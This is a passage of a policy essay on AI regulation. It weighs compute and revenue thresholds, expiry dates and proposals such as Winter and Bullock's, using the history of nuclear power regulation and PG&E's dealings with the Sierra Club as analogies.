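Advocates also say that they want to regulate only a few companies. California's law, for example, uses thresholds for both computing power and revenue. A computing threshold alone could cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run just above the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a law with only that threshold could apply to a university laboratory.

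A revenue threshold protects small developers much better, though inflation slowly weakens it. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed threshold of $500 million would be worth about $246 million in today's money after 24 years, the time between the Atomic Energy Act and the last American reactor orders. Neither kind of threshold limits how strict the rules can become for the companies above it.

An expiry date does more to prevent a ratchet, because supporters of a rule have to win the argument again to keep it. California's Proposition 9 would have imposed a nuclear moratorium of only five years, but voters rejected it. Germany's three-month halt in 2011 also had an end date, but it became permanent. An expiry date guarantees a new decision, but not that the rule will end. By contrast, the prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence would last until its opponents could prove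 that its conditions had been met.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose postponing most AI rules to avoid repeating the over-regulation of nuclear power, which they think probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. They concede that calls to regulate speculative AI risks look a lot like the calls to over-regulate nuclear power, but they point out that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes as important to the military as nuclear fission, governments will have to regulate it, and a government that has not prepared may do so harshly or incompetently.

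They want governments to hire experts, collect information from developers and create flexible legal powers now, while placing few restrictions on companies. The main cost would be public money, which they would spend almost without limit. They argue that so much is at stake that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for. They reject a licensing system that requires proof of safety in advance, partly because regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect.

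That stickiness is also a problem for Winter and Bullock's plan, because an agency with expert staff and flexible powers can tighten its rules without a new law, as the NRC did. They assume that better-informed officials will make better decisions, but the NRC had plenty of expertise. In a discussion on his newsletter, Roots of Progress, Crawford praises the engineering that contained the Three Mile Island accident and blames a system of review and approval that gave regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. An AI agency could be required to publish the costs and benefits of its rules and withdraw those whose costs are greater, but it would still depend on the politicians who appoint its leaders.

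PG&E's experience with the Sierra Club is a good test of whether such a bargain lasts. The company gave up the dunes for the club's support, and the club withdrew that support, restored it, and then opposed new reactors. Its 1974 resolution exempted plants already under construction, including Diablo Canyon, so in that respect it kept its word. But its promise did not bind Eissler or Friends of the Earth, who kept fighting the plant. PG&E finished it after a battle of about twenty years.

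An AI company that accepts a narrow law today is in a similar position. The researchers who helped design the law may be satisfied, but the unions, churches and consumer groups that joined the movement in 2026 did not agree to it, and future legislators can change its thresholds.
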